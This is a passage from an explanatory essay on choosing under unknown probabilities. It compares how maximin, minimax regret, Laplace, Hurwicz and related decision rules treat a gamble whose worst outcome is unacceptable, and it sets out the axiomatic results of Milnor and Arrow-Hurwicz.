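# Deciding Under Unknown Probabilities: Whether to Accept a Gamble with an Unacceptable Worst Case

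## What kind of choice is this?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends partly on things the chooser neither controls nor knows. Its descriptive branch covers how people choose, and its normative branch covers how a rational person should choose. The problem here is normative. A person can accept a gamble or keep what she has. The gamble will give her something wonderful if it goes well and something she regards as unacceptable if it goes badly. The question is whether she should accept when she can rank the three results but has no idea how likely the gamble is to go well.

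Normative decision theory takes the person's goals as given. In *Decision Theory*, Hansson (1994) gives the example of a theorist who advises a general on how to win the war and leaves aside whether he should want to win it. Likewise, there is no need to dispute her view that one of the outcomes is unacceptable. The implications of that view depend on what she means by "unacceptable".

### The gamble as a table

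W stands for the wonderful outcome, S for the status quo and U for the unacceptable outcome. The choice fits into a small table, which decision theorists call an outcome matrix.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | W | U |
| Decline | S | S |

The rows are acts, the columns are states, and the cells hold outcomes. The standard definitions come from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An outcome (Savage wrote "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns one outcome to each state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as the same act.

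In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage then considers a cook who also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. He adds columns to the table for this second uncertainty, which gives four states: the egg is good or rotten, and one rotten egg does or does not spoil an omelet. Anyone who draws the two-column table for the gamble therefore assumes that the person choosing knows what each act would yield in each state and is uncertain only about which state she is in.

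Bradley, in *Decision Problems*, requires that the states in the columns exclude one another and cover every possibility, and notes that Savage also required them to be independent of the act. So here, accepting the gamble must not change the chance of the good state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* illustrates why with a choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. If moving aboard made the boat more likely to be seaworthy, the overall chance of a seaworthy boat would be the wrong probability to use in judging the move.

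Thoma's table has the same structure as the gamble. Staying at home yields "life as usual" whether or not the boat is sound. That row is a simplification, because her list of worries about the decision includes how bad the next winter will be in her home town. The two S's in the bottom row of the gamble are a similar simplification. They assume that declining is safe, so the person keeps the status quo in either state. Many real choices need a different bottom row because declining is also risky. For example, a patient who refuses a dangerous operation may die of the disease.

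The table also has only two rows. Hansson points out that in real life people can often invent further options, and that theorists close the list of options because a decision with an open list generally has no definitive solution. If someone could negotiate the stakes or ask for a week to investigate, their table would have more rows.

### Risk and ignorance

The discussion so far applies whether or not the person knows the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished two things that people ordinarily call "risk". He kept that word for cases where people can measure the chance, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases to count. In practice, an insurer who knows how often houses burn down can pool thousands of policies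 and predict the total claims fairly well, but a person facing a one-off gamble has nothing to pool it with.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa divided decisions into three kinds in a 1957 textbook that Hansson quotes. Under certainty, each act leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each act leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, as with a bet on a fair coin. Under what they called uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Hansson objects that many decisions, perhaps most, fall between the last two. When he left his umbrella at home one morning, he didn't know the chance of rain, but he knew it was between 5 and 99 per cent. So he uses "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities and "ignorance" for none.

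Peterson, in *Decisions under ignorance*, defines ignorance in the same strict way: the decision maker knows her alternatives and what outcomes they may have, but cannot assign any probability to the states. In his example, a diner chooses between monkfish, which will be good only if the chef is, and a hamburger, which almost any restaurant can make well. She knows too little about the restaurant to assign a probability to the chef being good. Usage varies, and Thoma uses "uncertainty" for every case where the agent is unsure what will happen. The gamble is a decision under ignorance in Peterson's sense.

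Knight doubted that his own distinction matters to someone who faces a single case, where he saw "no difference for conduct" between measurable and unmeasurable chances. The person turns her opinion into so many successes in so many trials and then feels about it as she would about any other probability. Knight adds that sensible people seldom treat a case as wholly isolated, and he allows only one exception, a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. So if U means ruin, his remark applies fully, and she will act on her hunch as though it were a measured chance. Knight seems to be describing what people do more than arguing that they should do it, but he anticipates the later Bayesian view that a person can always put some number on the odds.

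### What a ranking can settle

The person ranks W above S and S above U, and this ranking is enough to apply the principle of dominance. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and the principle is that she should then prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) applies the principle to two coin-tossing games, one of which pays a dollar more than the other however the coin falls. Neither game has a well-defined average payoff, yet the one with the extra dollar still seems plainly better.

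Dominance does not decide the gamble, because accepting is better in the good state (W beats S) and declining is better in the bad state (S beats U). The same is true of the omelet, where breaking the egg straight into the bowl is best if the egg is good and worst if it is rotten, and throwing it away is best only if it is rotten. Dominance cannot decide any choice that has a real upside and a real downside.

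She could assign numbers to the outcomes to match her ranking. Utilities that record only the order of the outcomes are called ordinal utilities, and for W, S and U the numbers 100, 0 and −1 record that order as well as 100, 0 and −1,000 do. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state. If the good and bad states are equally likely, accepting has an expected utility of 49.5 when U is −1 and −450 when U is −1,000, while declining has 0 in both cases. The first set of numbers therefore favors accepting and the second favors declining, because the ranking alone does not show how much worse U is than S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concludes more generally that comparing expected utilities makes no sense when the utilities are merely ordinal.

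### The break-even probability

Interval utilities measure how far apart outcomes are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to find these utilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

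The same procedure works for the gamble. Let *p* be the chance of the good state. Accepting and declining have equal expected utility when

*p* × W + (1 − *p*) × U = S

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (W − U) = S − U, and so

*p* = (S − U) / (W − U)

This is the break-even probability, above which accepting has a higher expected utility than declining. If W is 100, S is 0 and U is −1,000, the break-even probability is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

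| Chance of W | Expected utility of accepting | Expected utility of declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −450 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −10 | 0 |
| 10/11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 0 |

The zero and the minus sign have no meaning on their own. Interval utilities are like temperatures, where Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes. Adding 1,000 to all three numbers gives 1,100, 1,000 and 0, and the break-even probability is still 10/11. Thoma notes that the ratio between differences in utility stays the same across all such scales. Here the drop from S to U is ten times the rise from S to W, so the good state has to be at least ten times as likely as the bad one.

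This calculation is somewhat circular, because the break-even probability is the same quantity as the chance in the Ramsey lottery. A person who puts U at −1,000 has already said that she would want odds of ten to one. The calculation makes explicit the attitude she already has to the gamble at known odds, and lets her check it against other choices she would make.

Hansson thinks the best argument for expected utility is that it gives good results over many similar decisions, as bad luck in some cases cancels good luck in others. He contrasts a 0.001 chance of an event that kills 50 people with a 0.1 chance of one that kills a single person. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but he sees no compelling reason to go by those figures if the choice arises only once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defend expected utility without assuming repeated decisions. They proved that anyone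 whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four conditions ranks those lotteries as if by expected utility. A sufficiently dreadful U might lead someone to reject one of these conditions, continuity. For a person who accepts all four, 0.91 is the right threshold even for a gamble she will face only once.

### Three meanings of "unacceptable"

Setting U at −1,000 commits the person to reading "unacceptable" as a large but finite loss. The word is then an exaggeration, though a useful one. A high enough chance of W or a large enough prize would make the gamble worth taking. Raising W from 100 to 10,000, for example, lowers the break-even probability from 0.91 to 0.09.

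She might instead mean that U falls below a threshold. Hansson describes a man choosing how to spend an afternoon, with options worth 50, 50, 30 and −50. If the limit of acceptability is 25, he may pick any option except the one worth −50. Hansson complains that it is hard to set such a limit without being arbitrary. His afternoon options also have known results, so to apply the limit to a gamble, the person has to decide whether she rejects every act that *might* land below it or only acts that are too likely to. If she rejects them all, raising the prize to 10,000 makes no difference to her, and neither does moving U from −1,000 to −2,000 if both are below the limit.

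Or she might mean that nothing outweighs U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a moral prohibition on killing an innocent person, whatever else is at stake, and suggests that the best model of it may be a lexical ranking, in which one concern comes first and everything else only breaks ties. No ordinary utility can express this. The break-even probability is about 0.990 if U is −10,000 and about 0.9999 if U is −1,000,000, but it stays below 1 however low U goes. If nothing outweighs U, she would have to be certain of avoiding it to accept the gamble. Many acts carry some tiny chance of killing an innocent person, so a prohibition that covered all of them would rule out much of ordinary life.

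### What the unknown probability leaves open

Suppose U is a large finite loss of −1,000. If the person knew the chance of W, she could decide by comparing it with 10/11, assuming she maximises expected utility. Evidence that placed the chance firmly on one side of 10/11 would also be enough.

Partial knowledge of the probabilities may still not settle the choice, as Hansson's umbrella example illustrates. He values carrying the umbrella at 15 in any weather, and going without it at 18 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. At a 10 per cent chance of rain, going without it has an expected utility of 16.2, so he should leave it at home. At 50 per cent, going without it has an expected utility of only 9, so he should take it. Taking it becomes the better choice once the chance of rain exceeds one in six. That morning he knew only that the chance lay somewhere between 5 and 99 per cent, so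 either choice could have been the better one.

The person with the gamble knows less than that. For her, the probability of W could be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected utility of accepting could be anything from −1,000 to 100, while declining is worth 0 regardless. To choose by a rule, she needs one that either does without the probability, as maximin and the other classical rules do, or supplies it.

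## What do the classical rules say about the gamble?

Most of the rules for choosing without probabilities date from the 1940s and early 1950s, when statisticians and economists were building modern decision theory. Each rule ranks the acts using only the entries in the outcome matrix. Sniedovich remarks in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that decision theory still has no universally accepted recipe for such choices, even though the tables look simple. The rules differ in which act they favor and how much information about W, S and U they require.

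### Rules that need only a ranking

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced maximin. The person looks up the worst outcome of each act and chooses the act whose worst outcome is best. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of act *a* in state *s*, she chooses the act that achieves

max over *a* of [ min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

The worst outcome of accepting is U, worth −1,000, and the worst outcome of declining is S, worth 0, so she declines. Wald made a modest case for the rule, remarking in 1950 that it seems "in general, to be a reasonable solution" when the experimenter has no prior probabilities (quoted in Manski 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*).

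Maximax is the optimist's version, in which she compares only the best outcomes. W is better than S, so she accepts. She would also accept if W were worth 1 and U were worth −1,000,000, because U is not part of the comparison.

Maximin can fail to favor the better act when two acts share the same worst outcome. Suppose someone offers the person a free ticket that yields W in the good state and S in the bad one, and she gets S in both states if she declines. The worst outcome is S either way, so by maximin she should be indifferent, even though the ticket dominates, since it is better in the good state and no worse in the bad one. Leximin (short for lexicographic maximin) avoids this problem by comparing the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if the worst are equally good, and so on. The ticket's outcomes in ascending order are S and W, and the outcomes of declining are S and S, so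 under leximin she takes the ticket. For the original gamble, leximin gives the same result as maximin because the worst outcomes already differ.

### Rules that need numbers

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximin and maximax in February 1951, in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts the history. She picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best case and gives the rest to the worst case:

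score = α × best utility + (1 − α) × worst utility

Accepting scores 100α − 1,000(1 − α), or 1,100α − 1,000, and declining scores 0, so she accepts only if α is above 10/11. This is also the break-even probability, because with only two states α takes the place of the probability of W in the calculation. α is supposed to measure her optimism, not how likely W is, but the rule doesn't specify how optimistic she should be. Someone who doesn't know whether the probability of W is above 10/11 may not find it much easier to say whether their optimism is.

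The Hurwicz rule scores an act using only its best and worst payoffs, even when there are more than two states. An act that pays 100 in ninety-nine states and −1,000 in one therefore gets the same score as one that pays −1,000 in ninety-nine states and 100 in one.

Under Laplace's rule, also called the principle of insufficient reason, the decision maker treats the *n* listed states as equally likely and averages the utilities. Accepting scores (100 − 1,000)/2 = −450, so she declines. Sinn (1980) defended the rule. He objected that Savage's approach relies on the decision maker's own subjective probabilities but doesn't specify what they should be, and he argued that under complete ignorance each state should get 1/*n*. The average depends on how she lists the states, since splitting the bad state in two would lower it to about −633.

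Minimax regret usually goes under Savage's name, from a paper of 1951, though Sinn also credits Niehans, who published in 1948. The regret of an act in a state is the gap between the act's utility and the best she could have had in that state:

regret of *a* in *s* = (best utility available in *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)

She finds the largest regret for each act and chooses the act for which it is smallest.

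| | Regret in good state | Regret in bad state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decline | 100 | 0 | 100 |

She declines under this rule. Savage disliked the word "regret" and wrote "loss" instead. He thought "regret" was emotionally charged and wrongly suggested that the person must eventually find out what she missed. Someone who declines the gamble may never learn which state she was in, but her regret in the technical sense is the same whether or not she does.

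If U were −1 instead of −1,000, the ranking of the outcomes would be unchanged, and so would the choices under maximin, maximax and leximin. But she would accept under both Laplace's rule and minimax regret, and the Hurwicz threshold would fall to 1/101. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) notes the oddity that a theory meant to do without probabilities starts by assuming that a person handles them in an orderly way, since interval utilities come from her preferences among lotteries with known odds. Maskin therefore worked out which results still hold if outcomes are only ranked. His characterisations of maximin and leximin do, given some conditions on how many distinct levels the ranking has, but those of the Hurwicz and Laplace rules do not.

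### Raising the prize

The rules also respond differently to a bigger prize. The table shows the effect of raising W from 100 to 10,000 with everything else fixed.

| Rule | W = 100 | W = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, leximin | Decline (−1,000 against 0) | Decline (−1,000 against 0) |
| Maximax | Accept (100 against 0) | Accept (10,000 against 0) |
| Hurwicz | Accept if α > 10/11 | Accept if α > 1/11 |
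| Laplace | Decline (−450 against 0) | Accept (4,500 against 0) |
| Minimax regret | Decline (1,000 against 100) | Accept (1,000 against 10,000) |

Under maximin and leximin no prize is ever large enough, because W never enters the comparison.

Laplace's rule and minimax regret switch between accepting and declining at the same point, and in a table like this one they always will. By Laplace's rule she accepts if (W + U)/2 is greater than S, which rearranges to W − S > S − U. By minimax regret she accepts if the largest regret from accepting, S − U, is smaller than the largest regret from declining, W − S. These are the same condition. So a person who adopts minimax regret to avoid assigning a probability to the good state will choose exactly as if she had assigned it one half.

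*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) has a similar result for public policy. A planner knows average welfare under the current policy, but knows only a range for average welfare under a proposed policy. The range depends on how many people prefer the proposal in a vote. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the proposal if the midpoint of the range is above the current average. If welfare runs from 0 to 1 and the current average is 0.6, more than 60 per cent must prefer the proposal. Under maximin, the planner keeps the current policy however people vote.

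Laplace and regret can disagree in larger tables. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives the example of an investor choosing among stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. Removing a dominated stock leaves four.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| Stock 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| Stock 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 |
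| Stock 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 |

The investor buys stock 1 under maximin, stock 3 under maximax, and stock 2 under minimax regret. Laplace's rule and the Hurwicz rule with equal weights both favor stock 4, so every stock is chosen by at least one rule. Some margins are tiny. For example, the largest regret is 26 for stock 2 and 27 for stock 4.

### How maximin differs from minimax regret

At the original stakes, the person declines under both maximin and minimax regret. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though they yield the same choice only in special cases. Both rules are meant to find an act that works uniformly well across all states, but they define "well" differently. Under maximin she compares acts by their worst possible outcome, and under minimax regret by their largest possible shortfall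 from the best she could have achieved in the same state.

Manski had earlier identified the main special case, in which the best achievable result is the same in every state. If that result is B, an act's regret in any state is B minus its utility, so its regret is largest where its utility is lowest. Minimizing the largest regret is then the same as maximizing the lowest utility. The gamble doesn't meet this condition, because the best available result is W in the good state and S in the bad one. The two rules agree at W = 100 only because of the particular numbers, and they disagree once W exceeds 1,000.

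The confusion also has a historical source. Savage recalls that Wald always stated his rule in terms of negative income, which makes it maximin, but regarded the typical problem as one where the best attainable income is zero in every state. In such problems, maximin and the regret version are the same. Savage thought the regret version was Wald's own idea until Wald told him otherwise.

### Where maximin goes wrong

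Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines two people who find a discarded plastic bag in a park and don't know what is in it. The first offers the second a bet. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green ink, the second pays a penny, and otherwise the second receives a million pounds. Under maximin the second should refuse, since losing a penny is worse than losing nothing. Leximin gives the same answer, because it compares better outcomes only when the worst ones tie. Under minimax regret the second should accept, because the largest possible regret is a penny from accepting and a million pounds from refusing.

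A defender of maximin could object that this isn't a case of ignorance. Everyone knows that plastic bags hardly ever contain inscribed tetrahedra, and the example is persuasive partly because of that knowledge. Schwarz could accept this reply, since he doubts that anyone is ever wholly unable to assign probabilities. But the example still works if we replace the tetrahedron with something the two people know nothing about, such as which of two lights is on inside a sealed box. Turning down a million pounds for fear of losing a penny would still be a mistake. Maximin takes no account of how much is at stake on each side. This is less of a problem in the original gamble, where U is dreadful, but under maximin the person would decline even if U were only a penny worse than S.

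Maximin is not reliably cautious, either. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe how a scenario in which every option does very badly determines the maximin choice, even though the options barely differ in that scenario. For example, suppose the gamble has a third state, an unrelated disaster that leaves the person at −10,000 if she has declined and at −9,999 if she has accepted. Accepting now has the better worst outcome, so under maximin she accepts, even though the probability of U has not changed. Her largest regret is still 1,000 if she accepts and 100 if she declines, so under minimax regret she still declines.

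Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random tables with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. Applying the worst-case rule to costs gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. The gap is small, and the simulation is weak evidence about problems where one outcome is far worse than the rest.

A more serious complaint is that, under maximin, evidence that the worst case is unlikely makes no difference to the choice. Savage gives the example of a person about to use a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 whatever its condition. Using it brings an injury worth −10 if it is defective and a benefit of 1 if it is sound. If she follows maximin, she will throw the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound.

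The same thing happens with the gamble. Suppose the person can take a free test that identifies the state correctly 99 times in 100. If she accepts only when the test reads "good", she will accept one time in a hundred in the bad state, and her expected utility in that state is −10. Always declining yields 0 there, so under maximin she ignores the test. Under minimax regret she uses it, because following the test has an expected regret of 1 in the good state and 10 in the bad state, while always declining has a regret of 100 in the good state.

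This matters in medicine and public policy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that maximin typically leads to "no-data rules" that keep the status quo whatever a study finds. Manski says the same of randomised trials. He adds that, in the usual balanced trial, minimax regret comes close to the sensible practice of choosing the treatment that did best.

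Recent work on states whose possibility is in doubt also favors regret. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each state a weight between 0 and 1 instead of classing it as possible or impossible. The weights need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Weighted minimax regret always meets the three conditions that Dominitz and Manski think a reasonable rule should meet, while weighted maximin often fails at least one. Suppose the gamble's good state has weight 1 and its bad state has weight *m*. The weighted regrets are 1,000*m* for accepting and 100 for declining, so she accepts once *m* falls below 0.1. Under weighted maximin, accepting scores −1,000*m* and declining scores 0, so she declines whenever *m* is above 0. Even at *m* = 0, when the bad state has dropped out and accepting is certain to bring W, she is only indifferent.

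### An unchosen option can change the regret choice

Minimax regret is peculiar in that adding an option can change the regrets of the existing ones. Suppose the person gets a third option, a reckless gamble that pays 5,000 in the good state and loses 6,000 in the bad one. The best available result in the good state is now 5,000, so the regret for each original option in that state rises.

| | Regret in good state | Regret in bad state | Largest regret |
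|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4,900 | 1,000 | 4,900 |
| Decline | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Reckless gamble | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Adding the reckless gamble leads her to accept the original gamble, which she previously declined, even though she still doesn't want the reckless one. The reckless gamble only raises the best payoff available in the good state. Both of her other options now fall far short of that payoff, which nearly eliminates the advantage of declining. Maximin, Hurwicz and Laplace cannot produce this reversal because they score each act independently of the others.

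The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Manski replies that Chernoff only appealed to intuition and never explained why an unchosen option should make no difference. Manski thinks the reversal matters only if it lowers welfare, and he observes that when minimax regret selects a single act, no other act dominates it. This defence is fair if the list of options is fixed, but weaker if someone else writes the list, because they could get the person to accept the gamble just by offering her the reckless one as well.

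Anderson and Zachary worry about this in infrastructure planning, where the rule is popular under the name "Least Worst Regret". Planners like it partly because a clear procedure with no disputed probabilities protects them from suspicions of favoritism when they choose between firms. But if the firms propose the projects, they can try to game the result. Anderson and Zachary also note that choices between pairs can form a cycle. Take three acts that pay (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) across three states. By minimax regret, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

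### Letting a coin decide

Wald pointed out that, besides accepting or declining outright, the person can leave the choice to a random device. Savage calls this a mixed act and gives the example of someone in a rental library who flips a coin to choose between two equally horrifying detective stories.

Suppose she accepts with probability *q*. In the good state her expected regret is 100(1 − *q*), because she misses W whenever she declines. In the bad state it is 1,000*q*. Raising *q* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

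100(1 − *q*) = 1,000*q*, which gives *q* = 100/1,100 = 1/11

Her largest expected regret is then about 91, slightly below the 100 from declining outright. The probability of accepting that minimizes this regret is always one minus the break-even probability, so if W were 10,000 she would accept with probability 10/11.

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, shows that with two options, neither of which dominates the other, minimax regret always calls for some randomising. Maximin calls for it only in some payoff tables. It doesn't here, because both acts do worst in the bad state and any chance of accepting lowers expected utility in that state. If one act gave utilities of 1 and 0 in the two states and the other gave 0 and 1, choosing by a fair coin would guarantee an expected utility of one half, and maximin would favour the coin. A person who maximises expected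 utility never gains by randomising, because an average of two expected utilities cannot exceed the larger one.

Savage was uneasy about some of the implications of minimax regret. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person should toss a coin to decide whether to bet on obsolescence, but Savage thought his readers would happily bet against it. He concluded that the rule could not be defended categorically. He did find it acceptable when the most a person could lose by following it was quite small compared with what she could lose by some serious alternative. She can then disregard a friend's confident tip, because she knows she can't lose much by her own choice.

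Manski's 2026 paper applies mixed choices to a different problem, in which a planner may divide a large population of patients between two treatments. The mathematics is the same, with *q* as the share who get the new treatment. If the old treatment has an average value of 0 and the average value of the new one lies somewhere between −1,000 and 100, the planner gives the new one to one patient in eleven. Manski argues for dividing the patients because giving everyone the same treatment risks one large error, while a division makes both possible errors but keeps each of them smaller. A single person cannot divide the gamble this way. The random device makes her accept or reject all of it, so in the bad state she ends up with either S or the full −1,000, and the figure of 91 is only an average over the device's results.

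## Can any rule be proved correct?

The classical rules disagree about the gamble, and someone who likes one of them can usually find a reply to each awkward example. Theorists use the axiomatic method to try to settle the dispute in general. They list the properties a good rule should have, then work out which rules have all of them. If exactly one rule does, anyone who accepts the properties has a proof of that rule. If none does, at least one property must be given up, however plausible it looked. In *Decision-making under ignorance*, Cordone (2024) warns computer science students that no rule will have every property they want.

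### Milnor's conditions

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), which appeared in a book in 1954, compared the rules in this way. Milnor had just finished an undergraduate degree and was starting doctoral work on knots, according to Richard Pettigrew's blog post *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*.

Maximin, the Hurwicz rule, Laplace's rule and minimax regret all satisfy the same five of Milnor's conditions. The person must be able to rank all the acts consistently. Her ranking must not depend on the names or order of the rows and columns (symmetry). She must prefer one act to another if it is better in every state. Her ranking must stay the same if she multiplies every utility by the same positive number or adds the same number to every utility. Her ranking must also be continuous, which means that if she would choose an act in each of a series of tables whose utilities converge, she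 can still choose it in the table they converge to.

Four more conditions divide the rules:

- Row adjunction: adding an act to the table does not change how she ranks the others.
- Column duplication: adding a copy of an existing column does not change her ranking.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state does not change her ranking.
- Convexity: if she is indifferent between two acts, tossing a fair coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.

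| | Maximin | Hurwicz (α above 0) | Laplace | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column duplication | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Column linearity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Minimax regret violated row adjunction when adding the reckless gamble changed its choice. Column linearity is less familiar. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides from TU Delft, calls it "bonus invariance", since a bonus she receives whichever option she chooses should not affect her choice. If she will receive an extra 2,000 in the bad state whether or not she accepts, accepting yields 100 or 1,000 and declining yields 0 or 2,000. Accepting now has the better worst outcome, so she switches to accepting under maximin. She still declines under Laplace's rule and minimax regret.

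The switch may not be a mistake. With the bonus, she does worst in the good state, so a cautious person might reasonably start to worry about that state instead. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, think column linearity has little intuitive appeal.

No rule can satisfy the whole list. As Maskin reports, Milnor proved that consistent ranking, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity together leave only Laplace's rule, which fails column duplication. To apply these conditions to the gamble, we can add a third act that yields −450 in both states. By row adjunction, this does not affect her ranking of the other two acts. If we then raise every utility in the bad state by 550, accepting yields 100 in the good state and −450 in the bad one, and the third act yields the reverse. By symmetry, she is indifferent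 between them. By column linearity, adding 550 did not change her ranking, so she was already indifferent between accepting and a sure −450. Declining is better than a sure −450 in both states, so she declines. This argument uses no probabilities, but −450 is also the score that accepting gets under Laplace's rule.

A person who wants a rule must therefore decide which condition she cares about least. The Delft lecturer favors Laplace's rule because he or she considers row adjunction particularly important for the course's field, column linearity less important, and column duplication unimportant. Other people will rank the conditions differently. Sinn notes that Luce and Raiffa found Milnor's axioms rather technical and not very intuitively appealing.

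### Merging states

Column duplication seems harmless if the person knows nothing about the states. She could split the column for "good" into "good, on a weekday" and "good, at a weekend", and only her description seems to change. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) built their account of complete ignorance on this idea in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. They wanted a rule that did not presuppose a fixed list of states or give any state a special position. Hurwicz had a first version of the theorem by the end of 1951, and Kenneth Arrow later helped tidy it up.

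Pettigrew gives a simplified version in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. It has four conditions:

- Transitivity: if one act is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Weak dominance: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and an act that is better in every state is better overall.
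- Relabelling: it makes no difference which states an act's outcomes fall in.
- Merging: if each of two acts has the same outcome in two of the states, she can merge those states into one without changing how she ranks the acts.

The proof for three states needs only these acts:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | W | U | U |
| B | U | W | W |
| C | W | W | U |

A has the same outcome in states 2 and 3, and so does B, so she can merge those states. In the merged table, A yields W in the first state and U in the second, while B yields the reverse. She is therefore indifferent between A and B in the merged table by relabelling, and in the full table by the merging condition. C has the same outcomes as B in a different order, so she is indifferent between B and C. By transitivity, she is indifferent between A and C, even though A yields W in one state and C yields it in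 two.

Now take any act that yields W in state 1, U in state 3 and some outcome *x* between them in state 2. By weak dominance, it is at least as good as A and no better than C. Since A and C are equally good, this act is as good as both, whatever *x* is. So only the best and worst outcomes can matter to her. Weak dominance also implies that she must prefer one act to another if its best and worst outcomes are both better.

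Suppose the person lists 1,000 states. Accepting the gamble yields W in 999 of them and U in one, and declining yields S in all of them. She can merge the 999 good states into one, which gives the original table with one good state and one bad, so she must treat the two tables alike. As under the Hurwicz rule, she must also be indifferent between this gamble and one that yields U in 999 states and W in one.

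This seems absurd, but that is partly because we can hardly help reading 999 to 1 as the odds. If the states were balls in an urn, she would have a reason to count them, but she would no longer be ignorant. Someone who knew nothing could just as easily have split the bad state into 999 pieces.

The result holds even without states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, describe each act only by the set of its possible outcomes. Under their main axiom, if every outcome of one act is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first act must remain at least as good when the same outcome is added to both sets. Adding U to {W} and {S, W} therefore makes {U, W} at least as good as {U, S, W}. Adding W to {U, S} and {U} gives the opposite comparison. So the two sets are equally good, and adding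 the possibility of keeping the status quo to a gamble that could already bring W or U makes it neither better nor worse.

### Weighing the best against the worst

The Arrow-Hurwicz theorem does not determine how much weight to give the best and worst outcomes. Accepting has a better best outcome but a worse worst outcome than declining, so the theorem's four conditions allow either choice. Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule all satisfy them, and so do some rules in which the weights change with the size of the stakes. Milnor showed that adding completeness, continuity and indifference to the scale of the utilities leaves only the Hurwicz rule with a constant α, but α can still be anything from 0 to 1. The economist Ken Binmore argues that any unequal weights would be irrational. With equal weights (α = ½), accepting scores −450 and she declines, however many pieces she splits the good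 state into.

Milnor's derivation of maximin adds convexity, the condition that if she is indifferent between two acts, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. Suppose one act yields W only in state 2, another yields W only in state 3, and both yield U in all other states. She is indifferent between them. The coin toss gives her U in state 1 and an even chance of W or U, worth −450, in states 2 and 3. By convexity, it is at least as good as either act. It cannot be better, because only the best and worst outcomes count, and it has a lower best outcome and the same worst one. So a best outcome of −450 is as good to her as a best outcome of 100, provided the worst outcome is U. Repeating the step lowers the best outcome to −725, and further repetitions bring it as close to −1,000 as we like. By continuity, she must be indifferent between accepting the gamble and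 getting U for certain.

This is hard to believe, which counts against at least one of the conditions. If she ignores middle outcomes and the number of states, convexity rules out giving any weight to the prize, even though it seems harmless when she considers a coin toss between two equally good acts.

Maskin reached maximin without convexity by assuming that only the ranking of outcomes matters. He added weak pessimism, which requires that the decision-maker at least once reject an act whose best outcome is better than that of the act she chooses. One such choice then commits her to maximin. Suppose she turns down a gamble with the ranking W over S over U. Because only the ranking matters, she must also turn down every other gamble with that ranking, however large the prize and however mild the loss.

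### Splitting the good state

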